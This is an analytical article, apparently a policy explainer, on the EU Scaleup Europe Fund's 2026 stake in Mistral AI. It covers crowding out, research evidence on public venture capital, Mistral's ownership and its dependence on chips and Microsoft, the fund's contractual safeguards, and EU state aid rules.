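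In June, Sunday CET, a newsletter on European technology, criticized the fund on different grounds, calling the EU's investment bodies patches that stand in for missing private capital without creating the conditions for it to appear. That criticism depends on private money being scarce, whereas the objection to the Mistral deal depends on it being plentiful. Both can be right, since investors may compete for a few well-known AI companies and still avoid a company that needs €200 million for its first factory.

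One defence is that profits from established companies cover losses on risky ones. If the fund's €300 million in Mistral doubled, the profit would cover the complete loss of two investments of €150 million each. Venture funds normally work this way, though they generally pay profits out to their investors rather than passing them on to, say, a struggling quantum company. The risky companies benefit earlier, when a pension fund that would never finance twenty young technology companies on their own agrees to invest in a fund that also holds some large ones. This works only if the large companies are good investments at the price paid, and Mistral, at 24 times its hoped-for revenue, could easily turn out not to be.

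The defence also works only if EQT takes the risks that investing in big companies is supposed to make bearable. Planqc, the quantum company the fund backed in December, is the kind of risky investment the fund's supporters have in mind. The defence fails if the rest of the portfolio looks more like Lovable.

Another reply is that filling gaps was never the fund's only purpose. Vestbee suggested that the Mistral talks could mean the fund intended to compete for Europe's most strategically important deals. Lepke and colleagues, from EQT's own team, made the related argument in September that when European companies grow, the capital comes from outside Europe "and with it the ownership". If European ownership is the aim, crowding out an American investor would count as a success, even though Mistral could have found the money elsewhere.

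Investors' nationality may matter. Many fund managers surveyed by the EIF (2025) reported at least some change in companies' focus on Europe after American investors came in. They rarely saw the reverse when Europeans invested in American companies. These are the managers' impressions, however, and as with the relocation figures, the American investors may not have caused the change.

This reply is reasonable up to a point, but the fund could only just meet that standard with Mistral. A stake of 1% or 2% doesn't decide who owns a company. The fund would have to spend €2.1 billion, nearly everything it had raised by August, to shift the ownership of a €21 billion company by 10 percentage points.

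Supporters can also argue that a new fund needs well-known deals to attract investors. If Mistral's name brought in private money that then went to less famous companies, the investment would have been indirectly additional. Temasek did join the month after the Mistral round. But the fund could probably have attracted investors without Mistral. In July, before the fund had bought anything, EQT was already reporting stronger demand than it had expected, and in August the fund made two prominent deals, with ICEYE and Lovable.

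### The Jacques Delors Centre's advice

The Jacques Delors Centre recommended that the fund make large investments, choose risky technologies with a large potential payoff, and keep the companies in Europe. EQT isn't bound by these recommendations, but they are a useful check because the Centre supported the fund and made them before anyone knew which companies the fund would invest in.

The Centre said the gap was in rounds of €100 million to €500 million and wanted the fund to invest there, partly so that it wouldn't pay for what the private sector could already deliver. The fund's own investment in Mistral was probably large enough, but the whole round was six times the upper limit. Lovable's $400 million round and Pigment's $250 million round fall within the range, while Tandem Health's was slightly too small.

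Making large investments also limits how many companies the fund can help. The Centre calculated that €5 billion would cover 50 companies at €100 million each. A €300 million stake in Mistral uses as much money as three of those investments.

Mistral's fit with the second principle is harder to judge. The Centre named advanced semiconductors, quantum technology, space systems, energy and decarbonisation as good candidates, and used software as its example of the kind of business that venture investors already like. Mistral began as something close to a software company, but it now has to spend billions on buildings and chips, and it could well fail against much richer competitors. However, there is no evidence that this risk had scared off private investors.

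A better argument for Mistral is the Centre's reasoning about spillovers, the benefits a company creates for others without being paid. Private investors tend to spend too little on companies with large spillovers because they can't collect the full value. Open-weight models are an unusually clear case, because a university or a rival start-up can download one and build on it, and Mistral may earn nothing. If the fund's money led Mistral to release more or better open models, the public would gain even if the shares did badly. But a share purchase alone doesn't oblige Mistral to keep its models open, and the money also pays for data centres and sales staff, whose benefits go mostly to Mistral and its customers.

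Mistral has its head office in Paris and the fund co-led the round, both of which the Centre had asked for as ways to keep companies in Europe. The Centre also hoped that leading a round would let the manager choose European co-investors, but the other two leads in this round were Korean and American.

The Centre also advised limiting the fund to companies with fewer than 500 employees, a simple way of directing money to firms that have few assets. Mistral is probably over that limit. With $1 billion of annual recurring revenue and 500 staff, it would earn

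$1 billion ÷ 500 = $2 million

per employee. Most software companies earn a few hundred thousand dollars per employee, and Mistral sends engineers to work inside its customers' teams, which takes a lot of people. An unusually lean Mistral could still qualify, but it would be an odd sort of company for a rule about small firms.

### Research on public venture capital

Studies of earlier programmes give some idea of when public money adds to private investment and when it replaces it, though they can't settle the Mistral case. The best-known international work compares companies by who financed them. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) looked at whether companies were later listed on a stock exchange or acquired, the two usual ways for venture investors to get their money out.

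Brander and colleagues found that companies with both public and private venture investors did better than those with only private ones if a moderate share of the money was public, but worse if the public share was large. The weak results came mostly from periods when private venture capital was abundant. The good results appeared only for venture firms that governments supported but did not own outright.

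Public investors may pick different companies, so differences in how those companies perform may not come from the public money. Brander and colleagues tried to address this with instrumental variables. This method relies on a factor that affects whether a company gets public money but has no other influence on how well it does, and uses only the variation in public funding that the factor explains. In their tests, hidden differences between the companies could not account for the results. But nobody can fully test the assumption that the factor has no other influence.

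In the published version of the research, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) found that companies with both public and private funding raised more than those with only private funding, and much more than those with only public funding. That could be partly because companies with expensive plans approach every investor they can find. Comparing whole markets is a more useful way to judge whether public money crowds out private money. Markets with more public venture capital had more venture-backed companies and more money per company, so public funding seemed mostly to add to private funding. But governments may have been drawn to markets that were already growing.

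These results suggest that the Scaleup Europe Fund has a sensible design, because a private firm manages it and the EU supplied at most about 4% of Mistral's round, assuming the fund invested €300 million. But the findings are averages for many companies, and private money for leading AI companies was plentiful in 2026. The 2010 study also counts any acquisition as a success, which would include a sale of Mistral to an American company that the Commission would consider a bad result.

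The Canadian evidence is less encouraging. Cumming and MacIntosh's *Crowding out private equity* (2006) examined labour-sponsored funds, which raised money from ordinary savers in return for tax credits. Because the credit repays part of the investment, savers can accept lower returns, and the funds can outbid private investors for the same company. Private funds then lose deals or overpay, their returns fall, and their institutional investors put their money elsewhere.

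Cumming and MacIntosh used data up to 2001 and found that the subsidised funds had displaced private ones. A 2016 post on Oxford Law Blogs reported very similar results from regressions with data up to 2011. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that generally opposes such subsidies, put the cost of the tax credits at about $300 million in 2006 in *The Failure of Labour Sponsored Funds*, and argued that they might have reduced the total supply of venture capital.

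A Canadian industry association disputed the research, according to Investment Executive, citing a study in which labour-sponsored funds had earned more than institutional venture funds over ten years. If correct, that finding weakens the claim that these funds were badly run. They may still have crowded others out, since a subsidised fund could earn good returns while driving away its competitors.

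For *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008) automatically collected information from websites to build a nearly complete data set of Canada's venture-backed companies. Companies with government-sponsored investors did worse on a variety of measures. Either these investors ended up with weaker companies, or they gave them less useful help afterwards. The researchers found suggestive evidence of less useful help and of crowding out, but warned that their data couldn't show whether the programmes had done more harm than good.

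The Scaleup Europe Fund differs greatly from the Canadian model. Its investors get no tax credit for joining, and the Commission shares gains and losses with them equally, so EQT has no subsidy to help it outbid others. The fund is also probably too small to drive private investors out of the market. If it invests €5 billion over five years, it will invest €1 billion a year, which is between 5% and 6% of the EU's later-stage venture investment of $21.3 billion (roughly €18 billion). It can still displace another investor in a particular round, and it may have done so in Mistral's.

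### The Innovation Council's own figures

The European Innovation Council's encouraging figures on companies it supports illustrate how hard additionality is to measure. The most striking come from the EIC Scaling Club, which gives 120 European technology companies mentoring, publicity and introductions to investors. In November 2026, Tech.eu's *EIC Scaling Club companies raise €4B, outpacing European deeptech peers* reported that, since joining, members had raised the equivalent of 128% of their earlier funding, compared with 56% for a control group.

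The control group consists of 240 companies that applied and didn't get in, as Stanciuc (2026), in *EIC Scaling Club deep tech scale-ups raised €4bn after joining, report says*, explained. Among members, 56% closed a funding round after joining, with an average of €60.6 million. In the control group 38% did, with an average of €39.7 million. These figures make it possible to work out roughly what each group raised in total:

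Members: 120 × 56% × €60.6 million = €4.1 billion

Control group: 240 × 38% × €39.7 million = €3.6 billion

Dividing by 128% and 56% gives earlier funding of about €26 million per member and €27 million per company in the control group. So the two groups had raised almost the same amount before the Club started, which makes the comparison fairer than many of its kind.

It still has a selection problem. The organisers wanted companies that could grow towards a €1 billion valuation, and chose them from more than 300 nominations, according to Tech.eu's *EIC Scaling Club companies double peer funding growth with 66% increase* (2026). The rejected companies missed out because of limited places or geographic constraints, but when places are limited, selectors keep the applicants they like best. Of two companies with the same past funding, one may be about to receive a large order and the other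 may be losing its chief engineer. Selectors and investors can both find that out, so the first company would raise more money even if the Club did nothing for it.

A few large deals also account for much of the result. Nine rounds of more than €100 million made up 51% of the money that members raised. Without them, the 128% would fall to about 63%. The control group's 56% probably includes some large rounds too, so comparing it with the 63% would be misleading.

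*The 'EIC Scaling Club' Case* (Siota, 2026), a study from IESE Business School, described the differences as associations, not proof of cause. It also disclosed that in the March figures, members had supplied their own data, while the control group's came from the Dealroom database. Companies know about all their funding rounds and a database may miss some, which would make the members look better by comparison. IESE and Tech.eu are both partners of the Club, so Siota had no obvious reason to criticize the Club.

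About 80% of the money that EIC Scaling Club members raised came in rounds with at least one public investor. IO+'s *EIC Scaling Club scale-ups outpace peers with €4B raised* (2026) treated this as a sign that public money had attracted private money. It could equally mean that public investors tend to join rounds that are already going well. In such a statistic, a €300 million investment from the fund would put the whole €3 billion Mistral round in the publicly backed total, although most of the other €2.7 billion would probably have come anyway.

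In a survey reported by Mugur (2026), in *EIC Fund*, 64% of companies with signed investment agreements called the EIC Fund essential to closing their round, and another 17% reported a positive effect. Companies have good reason to speak well of a shareholder whose support they may need again. Still, the answer is believable for many of them, because the EIC Fund backs young companies in small rounds, where a few million euros can decide whether a deal goes ahead.

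The Scaleup Europe Fund will eventually allow a better test. EQT will turn down most of the more than 125 companies it was following in July. The rejected companies would make a useful comparison group if EQT recorded now why it rejected each one, and especially which ones it nearly backed. Comparing those near misses with the companies it only just chose would remove much of the selection problem. Mistral would be of little use in that comparison because hardly any other European company resembles it.

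## Whether European capital keeps Mistral European

The Scaleup Europe Fund owns too little of Mistral to keep it in Europe by itself. Mistral's founders and the French government have more influence over whether it stays, and that influence doesn't depend on the fund's money.

The answer also depends on what "European" means. It can refer to who owns the shares, who votes and sits on the board, where the technology and staff are, or whose chips and cloud services the company needs. Mistral's founders run it from Paris, but foreign investors own a large part of it, and its data centres use chips from Nvidia, an American company.

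### Who owns the shares

Mistral doesn't publish a full list of stakes, but the amounts raised and valuations in its five rounds give an estimate of the founders' remaining stake. In the Series C, new investors paid €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, so they received 14.5% of the company and existing shareholders kept 85.5% of their earlier percentages. Repeating this calculation for each round gives the following estimates.

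| Round | Share of the company sold | Left with founders, staff and other original holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 44% | 56% |
| Series A | 21% | 45% |
| Series B | 8% | 41% |
| Series C | 15% | 35% |
| Series D | 14% | 30% |

The estimate counts only 80% of the Series B as share purchases, because the rest was probably debt. It also assumes that the founders never sold shares. If they did, their stake is smaller than the table shows.

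Investors therefore own about 70% of Mistral. ASML, the largest known outside shareholder, had about 11% before the Series D. Samsung has a little under 5% if it invested about €1 billion. PSG probably has a few per cent at most, and the Scaleup Europe Fund about 1.4% if it paid €300 million.

The American venture firms Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst led Mistral's seed, Series A and Series B rounds respectively. The shares sold in those rounds still make up about 43% of the company, although European investors such as Bpifrance bought some of them. Mistral stayed in Paris even though it took American lead investors at the stage when European start-ups most often relocate.

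The Series D hardly changed the balance. By Mensch's account, half of the money was European, so investors from outside Europe bought about 7% of the company. If they had owned 40% before, they would own 41% now:

40% × 0.857 + 7.1% = 41.4%

If they had owned 60%, their share would have fallen to about 59%.

The nationality of Mistral's investors can also be unclear. ASML is Dutch, but its shares trade on Nasdaq as well as in Amsterdam, and American fund managers are among its largest shareholders. Part of the profit on its Mistral stake therefore belongs to American savers. The stake is European in the sense that managers in the Netherlands decide what to do with it.

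### Who votes

The founders own 30% of Mistral's shares, but their share of the votes may be different. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French company form whose articles can give some shares more votes than others and leave most decisions to the president. The founders could therefore control Mistral with well under half of its shares. Mistral describes itself as "independent" in its joint announcement with Microsoft, *Microsoft and Mistral expand strategic partnership* (2026), but the announcement gives no voting figures.

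When ASML invested in 2025, it announced that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, would join Mistral's strategic committee, where ASML would have an advisory role. That gives ASML, the largest outside shareholder, early knowledge of Mistral's plans but apparently no power to stop them.

Investors in large private rounds usually negotiate vetoes over a few decisions, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. The buyers in a round often vote on these decisions as a group. If the Series D works that way, Samsung would have about a third of the group's votes and the fund at most about a tenth. The American firms that led the early rounds probably have similar rights. A sale of Mistral would then need the founders and several groups of investors to agree, and the fund's vote would matter only if the others in its group were closely divided.

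### Where the technology and the staff are

Mistral has its head office in Paris and other offices in places including the United States, Britain and Singapore. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that growth was particularly strong in Asia and North America. Selling abroad does not threaten a European company, but if most of its customers end up in America, the engineers who work inside customers' teams will have to be there too.

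Mistral's technology is hard to tie to a place. The company has published the parameters of its open-weight models, so an American company can use them as freely as a French one. Its unpublished models, training data and code remain exclusive, as does, above all, the knowledge of its researchers. But that knowledge moves easily, as it did when Mistral's three founders left the Google and Meta laboratories where they had learned much of their trade.

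Mistral could also remain European-owned while a foreign company hired its staff and licensed its models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, an American start-up, including two of its founders, and paid to license its models. Microsoft didn't buy the company, so a shareholder's veto over a sale might not have applied. A safeguard for Mistral would have to cover licences as well as shares, and even then it couldn't stop people from resigning.

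### Whose chips and whose cloud

Nvidia is a shareholder in Mistral and its most important supplier, so part of whatever it invests in Mistral probably returns to it as sales. European banks have also financed Nvidia's American chips. Seven banks, five of them French, lent Mistral money for its data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, which has 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The loan has limited recourse, meaning that the banks must rely mainly on the project for repayment.

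The site brought Mistral's computing capacity to 44 megawatts. Linklaters gives a target of 200 megawatts by the end of 2027, and Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) announced plans for up to a gigawatt by 2030. A gigawatt would be more than twenty times the company's capacity this spring, and nearly all of it would require new chips.

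The US government can restrict exports of such chips, and it nearly did so for some EU countries. A rule issued in January 2025 would have capped sales to many countries, including Poland but not France or Sweden, where Mistral has its sites. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. If the US stopped exports to France, the chips already in Bruyères-le-Châtel would keep working, probably for years, but Mistral's expansion would stop. By contrast, customers who use an American model over the internet could lose access the same day.

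Europe has some leverage in return, because the factories that make Nvidia's chips can't do so without ASML's machines. But the Dutch government decides on export licences for those machines, and ASML's stake in Mistral doesn't give Mistral that leverage.

### The agreement with Microsoft

Under Mistral's July 2026 agreement with Microsoft, Mistral is mostly the supplier of computing, although people often take the agreement to mean that Mistral depends on Microsoft's cloud. Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips in Europe, and Microsoft has made a multibillion-dollar commitment to use part of that capacity for its own cloud and AI services.

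A very large tenant creates a dependence of its own. Microsoft and Mistral published neither the exact sum nor the length of the contract. Suppose it is $3 billion over five years:

$3 billion ÷ 5 = $600 million a year

That would equal 60% of the $1 billion in annual recurring revenue Mistral hopes to reach by December. If Microsoft didn't renew, Mistral would have to keep paying for buildings and ageing chips and quickly find other users. Meanwhile, European companies can't use the capacity Microsoft has taken.

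Microsoft also sells Mistral's models. Mistral Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, a model that reads documents, are available through Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and the two companies plan to look for customers together. A bank that uses Mistral through Microsoft's ordinary cloud gets a French model from an American supplier, and US law can oblige American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in Europe. For sensitive work, the agreement also lets customers run the models on their own sites with no outside connection.

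By contrast, Microsoft's influence comes from its contracts with Mistral, and its shareholding hardly matters. If its €15 million investment from 2024 converted at the Series B valuation, Microsoft now owns about 0.2% of the company.

Mistral's idea of sovereignty depends more on the customer's control than on anyone's nationality. In the same August announcement, Mistral AI let customers choose whether to run their models in Europe or the United States, and said it would also host open models from other developers, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A customer who can download a Chinese model and run it in France doesn't need China's permission to keep using it. This position is coherent, but it fits poorly with a comment in the announcement by Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, who called innovating without relying on foreign actors "an imperative for Europe".

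### The American limits of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government decided to limit foreign access to two advanced models made by Anthropic. Landauro and Howcroft mention the decision in a single sentence that doesn't name the models or the countries affected, or give an end date. The limits would matter little to a German manufacturer if they applied only to a few hostile states, but would force it to find another supplier if they covered all foreigners. It is also unclear whether they were still in force at the time of Mistral's round.

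Bergqvist told Reuters that politics had affected access to AI and that customers should protect their supply, though he didn't name Anthropic. EQT also cited American restrictions in explaining its investment. Both have an interest in the argument, and neither gave figures for customers who switched because of the decision. The worry is still reasonable, because a company that runs its customer service on a model hosted by someone else can't do much if a government orders the supplier to stop.

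Open weights protect customers from that, at least for the version they have already downloaded. They don't guarantee access to the next version, or that the model will be very good. If the restricted American models are much better than Mistral's, European customers lose capabilities that Mistral can't yet replace.

The same reasoning applies to Mistral's foreign customers. For Samsung, France is the foreign country that might one day interfere, so Samsung has another reason to run the models on its own premises.

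### What the fund can require

The strongest public wording about keeping companies in Europe is in the European Innovation Council's work programme, which Science|Business quoted in May. According to the programme, the fund will ensure that companies "retain the majority of their value creation, including intellectual property, within the EU" or in countries associated with Horizon Europe.

This requirement is difficult to apply because value creation doesn't appear as a line in a company's accounts. If Mistral kept its patents and head office in Paris but earned 70% of its revenue in the United States, lawyers could argue either that most of the value was European or that most of it was American. The geographic limit is also loose. Britain is associated with nearly all of Horizon Europe, and South Korea with one part of it, so on a literal reading Mistral could move its intellectual property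 to South Korea and still comply. The fund's Investment Guidelines may well be stricter.

The work programme does not bind Mistral directly. It sets conditions for the use of the Commission's money. The Investment Guidelines turn those conditions into rules for EQT, which must write them into its contract with each company. If the contract with Mistral has no clause on intellectual property, the fund can't later rely on the work programme to impose one.

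Science|Business listed two further tools: a preference for European exits, meaning sales to European buyers or listings on European exchanges, and economic security safeguards in the guidelines and the terms of each investment. In the European Innovation Council's older programme for strategic technologies, for example, companies must keep key assets in the EU or associated countries, and investment agreements can add further protection case by case, according to the council's *FAQs*. A typical clause might require the fund's consent before a company transfers patents to a buyer outside Europe.

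Board seats are the least formal tool. Vestbee reported that the fund plans to take substantial minority stakes and active roles on companies' boards. A director hears about a possible sale early and can suggest other buyers, which may be more useful than a vote. But directors generally have to act in the interest of the whole company, so they would struggle to justify opposing a much better American offer on patriotic grounds. Whether the fund has a seat on Mistral's board isn't public.

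These tools suit a company in which the fund owns 20%. In a French public limited company, shareholders with more than a third of the votes can block a change to the articles of association. A third of Mistral would cost €7 billion, more than the fund's €5 billion target. With a stake of 1% or 2%, the fund has only the veto rights in its contract.

A contract can give a small shareholder strong rights, but Mistral might not have agreed to them. It had twenty-two other investors and could probably have replaced the fund's money, so EQT was in a weak position to demand a veto that Samsung or Andreessen Horowitz might dislike. The fund's conditions are therefore likely to be weakest in companies that can easily raise money elsewhere. A quantum company with no other lead investor would have to accept much stricter terms.

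### A sale or an American listing

If most of Mistral's shareholders agreed to sell the company to an American buyer, the Scaleup Europe Fund probably couldn't keep its shares out of the deal. Shareholder agreements usually include a drag-along clause, which lets a large enough majority force the others to sell on the same terms.

The French government could block a sale of Mistral to a foreign buyer. Foreign takeovers in sensitive sectors need the economy minister's approval, and artificial intelligence is on the list of critical technologies. Investors from outside the European Economic Area also need approval to hold more than 25% of the votes in an unlisted French company, or 10% in one listed on a regulated market. The minister can refuse or set conditions, such as keeping research in France. In 2020 the government opposed the sale of Photonis, a maker of night-vision components, to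 the American company Teledyne, and Photonis was later sold to a European buyer.

France doesn't need to buy or own shares to have this power, but the power has gaps. Samsung's stake of perhaps 5% is far below the threshold. Several American funds could each own 9% of a listed Mistral without approval, provided they didn't act together. The minister also defends French interests, which usually but not always match those of the EU.

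An American listing is a less immediate risk. Mensch told Bloomberg in January 2025 that Mistral was not for sale and planned to list. Bergqvist later told Landauro and Howcroft that the timing of any listing was "still up in the air". Neither has committed to a European exchange.

Criteo, a Paris advertising-technology firm, listed in New York in 2013 and remained a French company. But in October 2025 it announced plans to move its legal seat to Luxembourg, which it said would make a later move to the United States possible. The Jacques Delors Centre warned that a company listed abroad may shift its business there to attract local investors. Special rights for early investors also usually end when a company lists, so any veto the fund has over Mistral could disappear just as anyone becomes free to buy the shares.

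To address the problem, the Centre proposed tying the performance payments of the manager, EQT, to exits within the EU. Suppose the fund paid €300 million for its 1.4% of Mistral, EQT gets the usual 20% of the profit, and two buyers make offers.

| | American buyer offers €60 billion | European buyer offers €50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund's proceeds | €857 million | €714 million |
| Fund's profit | €557 million | €414 million |
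| EQT's 20% | €111 million | €83 million |

EQT earns €28 million more from the American sale. To remove that incentive, the fund could raise EQT's share of the profit to 27% for a European sale or cut it to 15% for an American one. With the higher share, the fund's other investors would bear the entire €143 million cost of choosing the lower offer, and a Dutch pension fund might reasonably object to that.

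The proposal would also need to define a European exit. An Amsterdam listing where Americans bought most of the shares would presumably qualify, although it might change the ownership more than a New York listing would. There is no public sign that the fund adopted the idea. It would make little difference at Mistral, where EQT would vote only 1.4% of the shares, and makes more sense for the fund's smaller companies.

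### British companies and Asian money

While EQT was negotiating with Mistral, governments were arguing about whether British companies could receive the fund's money. In June, Sifted (2026) reported that the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, hoped to take a stake in the fund, although UK companies weren't eligible for investment. By late July the sum under discussion was €150 million, according to Caproasia (2026). France objected, and *Storbritannien deltar i EU:s techfond* (Stenlund, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the French were irritated and that President Emmanuel Macron wanted Britain to earn its place. Vestbee wrote that several other EU countries had also challenged British access.

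Stenlund wrote that Britain was already contributing, but a week later the European Commission named no British institution among the founding investors, so the €150 million was probably still an offer. That sum would be 3% of a €5 billion fund, and more than the average commitment of several of the founders. The French position is a little awkward because no French institution is among the founders either. But France does pay into the EU budget, which Britain no longer does as a member.

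Britain is negotiating to join the part of Horizon Europe that covers the EIC Fund, and in the meantime the European Innovation Council treats British companies as if Britain had already joined. They can apply to the Scaleup Europe Fund, but the fund can't decide to invest in them until the amended agreement with Britain applies. To get an investment, ElevenLabs, the London voice company that was in talks with the fund, would have to wait until then or move out of Britain.

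Sunday CET accepted that reserving EU money for EU companies is a coherent industrial policy, but argued that Europe's technology industry is too weak and too interconnected to shut out British firms. The argument is strongest where British and continental companies share staff, suppliers and customers. It is weaker on security, because a British company that takes the money is outside EU law, and the EU can't easily stop the British government from approving its sale to an American buyer.

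Temasek joined the fund in October without a similar public quarrel, although Singapore, like Britain, is outside the EU. The rules treat the two cases differently because Temasek supplies money and doesn't receive it. It can't direct EQT's choices and has no vote at Mistral. Even if it had provided a tenth of the fund, its indirect stake in Mistral would be about 0.14%. But if the fund follows the usual practice of giving late investors a share of its earlier purchases, Singapore now indirectly owns a small part of the "European" half of Mistral's round.

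## What kind of industrial policy this is

Industrial policy is government action to help particular industries or companies grow. The EU's part in the Mistral round was a cautious form of it, because the European Commission put money into a fund and helped write its rules but left the choice of companies to EQT. In the same round, Luxembourg and France's Bpifrance went further and bought Mistral shares directly. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a fund ten times the size of the Scaleup Europe Fund, which could bring the EU closer to that approach.

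### What a government can do for an AI company

| Tool | What the government controls | Main risk | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | What the money pays for | Taxpayers get no share of a success | Horizon Europe research grants |
| Loan or guarantee | The repayment terms | A young company may be unable to repay | European Investment Bank loans |
| Public purchasing | The product it receives | Paying too much for a weaker product | Britain's 2025 promise to buy up to £100 million of AI hardware from start-ups |
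| Computing sites | Who uses the machines, and at what price | Idle or outdated chips | The EU's AI gigafactories |
| Direct shareholding | The company, the price and the votes | Propping up a favourite that is failing | Luxembourg's Mistral shares |
| Privately managed fund | The fund's rules and its manager | The manager puts profit before the public aim | Scaleup Europe Fund |
| Fund of funds | Which managers get money | Little say over technologies | European Tech Champions Initiative |

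The tools differ most in what the public gets back. Suppose a government puts €60 million into a company whose value then triples. A grant brings back nothing, and a five-year loan at 5% simple interest brings back €75 million. Shares would be worth €180 million if the company issued no new ones. If the company fails, the government can lose everything with any of the three, although lenders are repaid before shareholders.

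The Jacques Delors Centre therefore considers grants a good fit for projects that lack early revenue or mostly benefit the public, and shares a better fit for risky companies that could grow enormously. Mistral is in the second group because it already has revenue and could either end up worth several times its present value or lose to richer competitors.

A public computing site can serve Mistral's European competitors as well as Mistral, so the government doesn't have to decide which company is best. It does have to choose the chips, though, and may choose badly. In July 2026 the EU opened a €30 billion call for up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for AI, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). If all seven are built, that is about €4.3 billion per site, close to what Mistral is reported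 to be spending on its own.

Public purchasing also has the advantage that a ministry using Mistral's models every day finds out whether they work, while a shareholder learns mainly whether other investors will pay more for the shares.

### The bargain

The Commission gave up control in exchange for private money and professional judgment. The European Innovation Council calls this a market-based approach "without controlling market outcomes". If the fund reaches €5 billion, the Commission will have used €1 billion to help set the rules for €4 billion from other investors.

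It had to keep those rules fairly loose to get that money. A rule against software companies, for example, would have stopped the fund from investing in Lovable and directed more money to factories and quantum computers. It would also have made the fund riskier and slower to pay out, and some pension funds might have stayed away.

The case for the bargain is that officials and private managers are good at different things. Few officials have experience in judging a company's technology or negotiating a share price, and they find it hard to stop supporting a company once ministers have publicly backed it. A private manager with its own money at stake can sell more easily. But officials are better placed to see benefits that investors ignore, such as making Europe less dependent on one foreign supplier. Under the bargain, officials write those concerns into the rules and leave the investment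 decisions to EQT.

The fund faces two opposite criticisms. One is that it picks national champions, companies that a government favours because it wants a strong domestic firm in an important industry. Favouring one company puts its competitors at a disadvantage, and a government that has publicly backed a champion has a reason to rescue it later. Mistral looks like a champion because hardly any other European company builds large general-purpose models, so supporting European models largely means supporting Mistral. But the Commission had no vote on the investment, and other European AI developers can still apply to the fund.

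The other criticism is that the Scaleup Europe Fund is an ordinary private fund with public money in it. Its sector list excludes very little, and EQT's profit share presumably depends on returns, not on what a company does for Europe. Private investors also invested in Mistral, Lovable and Pigment. Of the fund's first six companies, planqc seems the one an ordinary growth fund would be most likely to turn down.

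The second criticism fits the evidence better so far. The two criticisms are not entirely opposed, though, because political support makes a company more valuable. A company that governments want to succeed is more likely to win public contracts and less likely to face a sudden foreign takeover. EQT could therefore choose Mistral, as politicians would have, for purely commercial reasons.

### When public money counts as state aid

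EU law limits how member states can subsidise companies. EUR-Lex's *Notion of State aid* summarises Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as covering aid from a member state, or through state resources in any form, that threatens to distort competition by favouring certain companies. Unless an exemption applies, a government must tell the Commission about planned aid and wait for approval. If a government pays unlawful aid that the Commission later finds incompatible with EU rules, that government must recover the money with interest.

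The European Commission's €1 billion in the Scaleup Europe Fund is very probably not state aid to Mistral, because no national authority chose the company. In its 2016 notice on state aid, the Commission treats EU money as state money if national authorities have discretion over its use, especially over who receives it. Money that the EU awards directly, without national discretion, falls outside the rules. The notice's examples include directly managed funding from Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe.

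The €200 million from Denmark's EIFO is different because it comes from a member state. Having a private manager doesn't necessarily remove the state's responsibility, because under the notice a government is still responsible for an advantage it grants through a private body it has appointed.

The next question is whether the company received an advantage, meaning something it could not have got on normal market terms. For investments, the Commission applies the market economy operator test, which compares the public investor with a private one of similar size in similar circumstances. If the private investor would have accepted the same deal, there is no advantage and so no aid.

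The simplest way to pass the market economy operator test is to invest pari passu with private investors. The European Commission's *The Market Economy Operator Test for Risk Finance Measures* (2024) sets out four conditions for doing so. The paper covers programmes that support start-ups and smaller companies, but it takes the conditions from the general notice, so they are a reasonable guide to the Mistral round.

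| Condition | Mistral's Series D |
| --- | --- |
| Public and private investors have the same terms, risks and rewards | Probably met, though any special rights are not public |
| They invest at the same time | Met if all bought in the same transaction |
| Private investors supply a significant share, at least 30% | Met, because investors from outside Europe supplied half |
| Their starting positions are comparable | Uncertain for Luxembourg and Bpifrance |

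The test is easier to meet for the fund itself. EIFO invests on the same terms as pension funds and foundations, and private investors had supplied just over half of the money by August, well above 30%.

### Bpifrance and Luxembourg

Luxembourg's purchase is plainly a decision by the state. Bpifrance is a public investment bank, so a complainant would also have to show that the French authorities were involved in its decision. The complainant would not have to prove that a minister gave an order, because under the 2016 notice the Commission can infer the state's involvement from evidence such as the body's purpose and how closely officials supervise it. The notice cites a case about public development banks that pursue policy aims, and Bpifrance would probably qualify as one.

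Neither Luxembourg nor Bpifrance can use the other's investment to show that the price was fair, because the 2024 guidance does not count banks with a public mandate to promote development as private investors. Both have to compare themselves with companies such as Samsung and Advent.

The choice of comparison matters because of the fourth condition. Bpifrance already owned Mistral shares, and an existing shareholder may invest more to protect what it has, so the fairest comparison is with private shareholders that also bought again, such as Index Ventures and Lightspeed. Luxembourg was a new shareholder, but its earlier partnership with Mistral included new offices in the country. If it paid more than the shares were worth because it wanted the jobs at those offices, it didn't act as a private investor would.

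Samsung is a weak comparison for a similar reason: it expects to use Mistral's models in its chip business, and under the guidance a supply relationship can distort the comparison. Advent and BlackRock's clients are much better comparisons because they are the round's purely financial newcomers. They accepted a valuation of more than €21 billion, and if Luxembourg and Bpifrance paid the same price for the same kind of share, both very probably pass the test.

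Failing one of the four conditions would not prove that there was aid. A government can also rely on a proper valuation made before it invested, or on the prices of similar deals. Even if the price was too high, the aid would normally be only the excess. Suppose Luxembourg invested €50 million and a seventh of that was overpayment:

€50 million ÷ 7 = about €7 million

There is no public sign of a state aid case against either investor. If a competitor complained, the Commission's competition department would have to judge a price that a fund with €1 billion of Commission money had agreed to pay, and perhaps helped to negotiate. That would be uncomfortable, even though the department has a long record of ruling against powerful governments and its decisions can be challenged in court.

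### The Commission as investor and regulator

The Commission also affects Mistral more directly, by enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It enforces these rules across the EU through its AI Office. Its powers to do so began on 2 August 2026, two days before it adopted the legal documents for the Scaleup Europe Fund.

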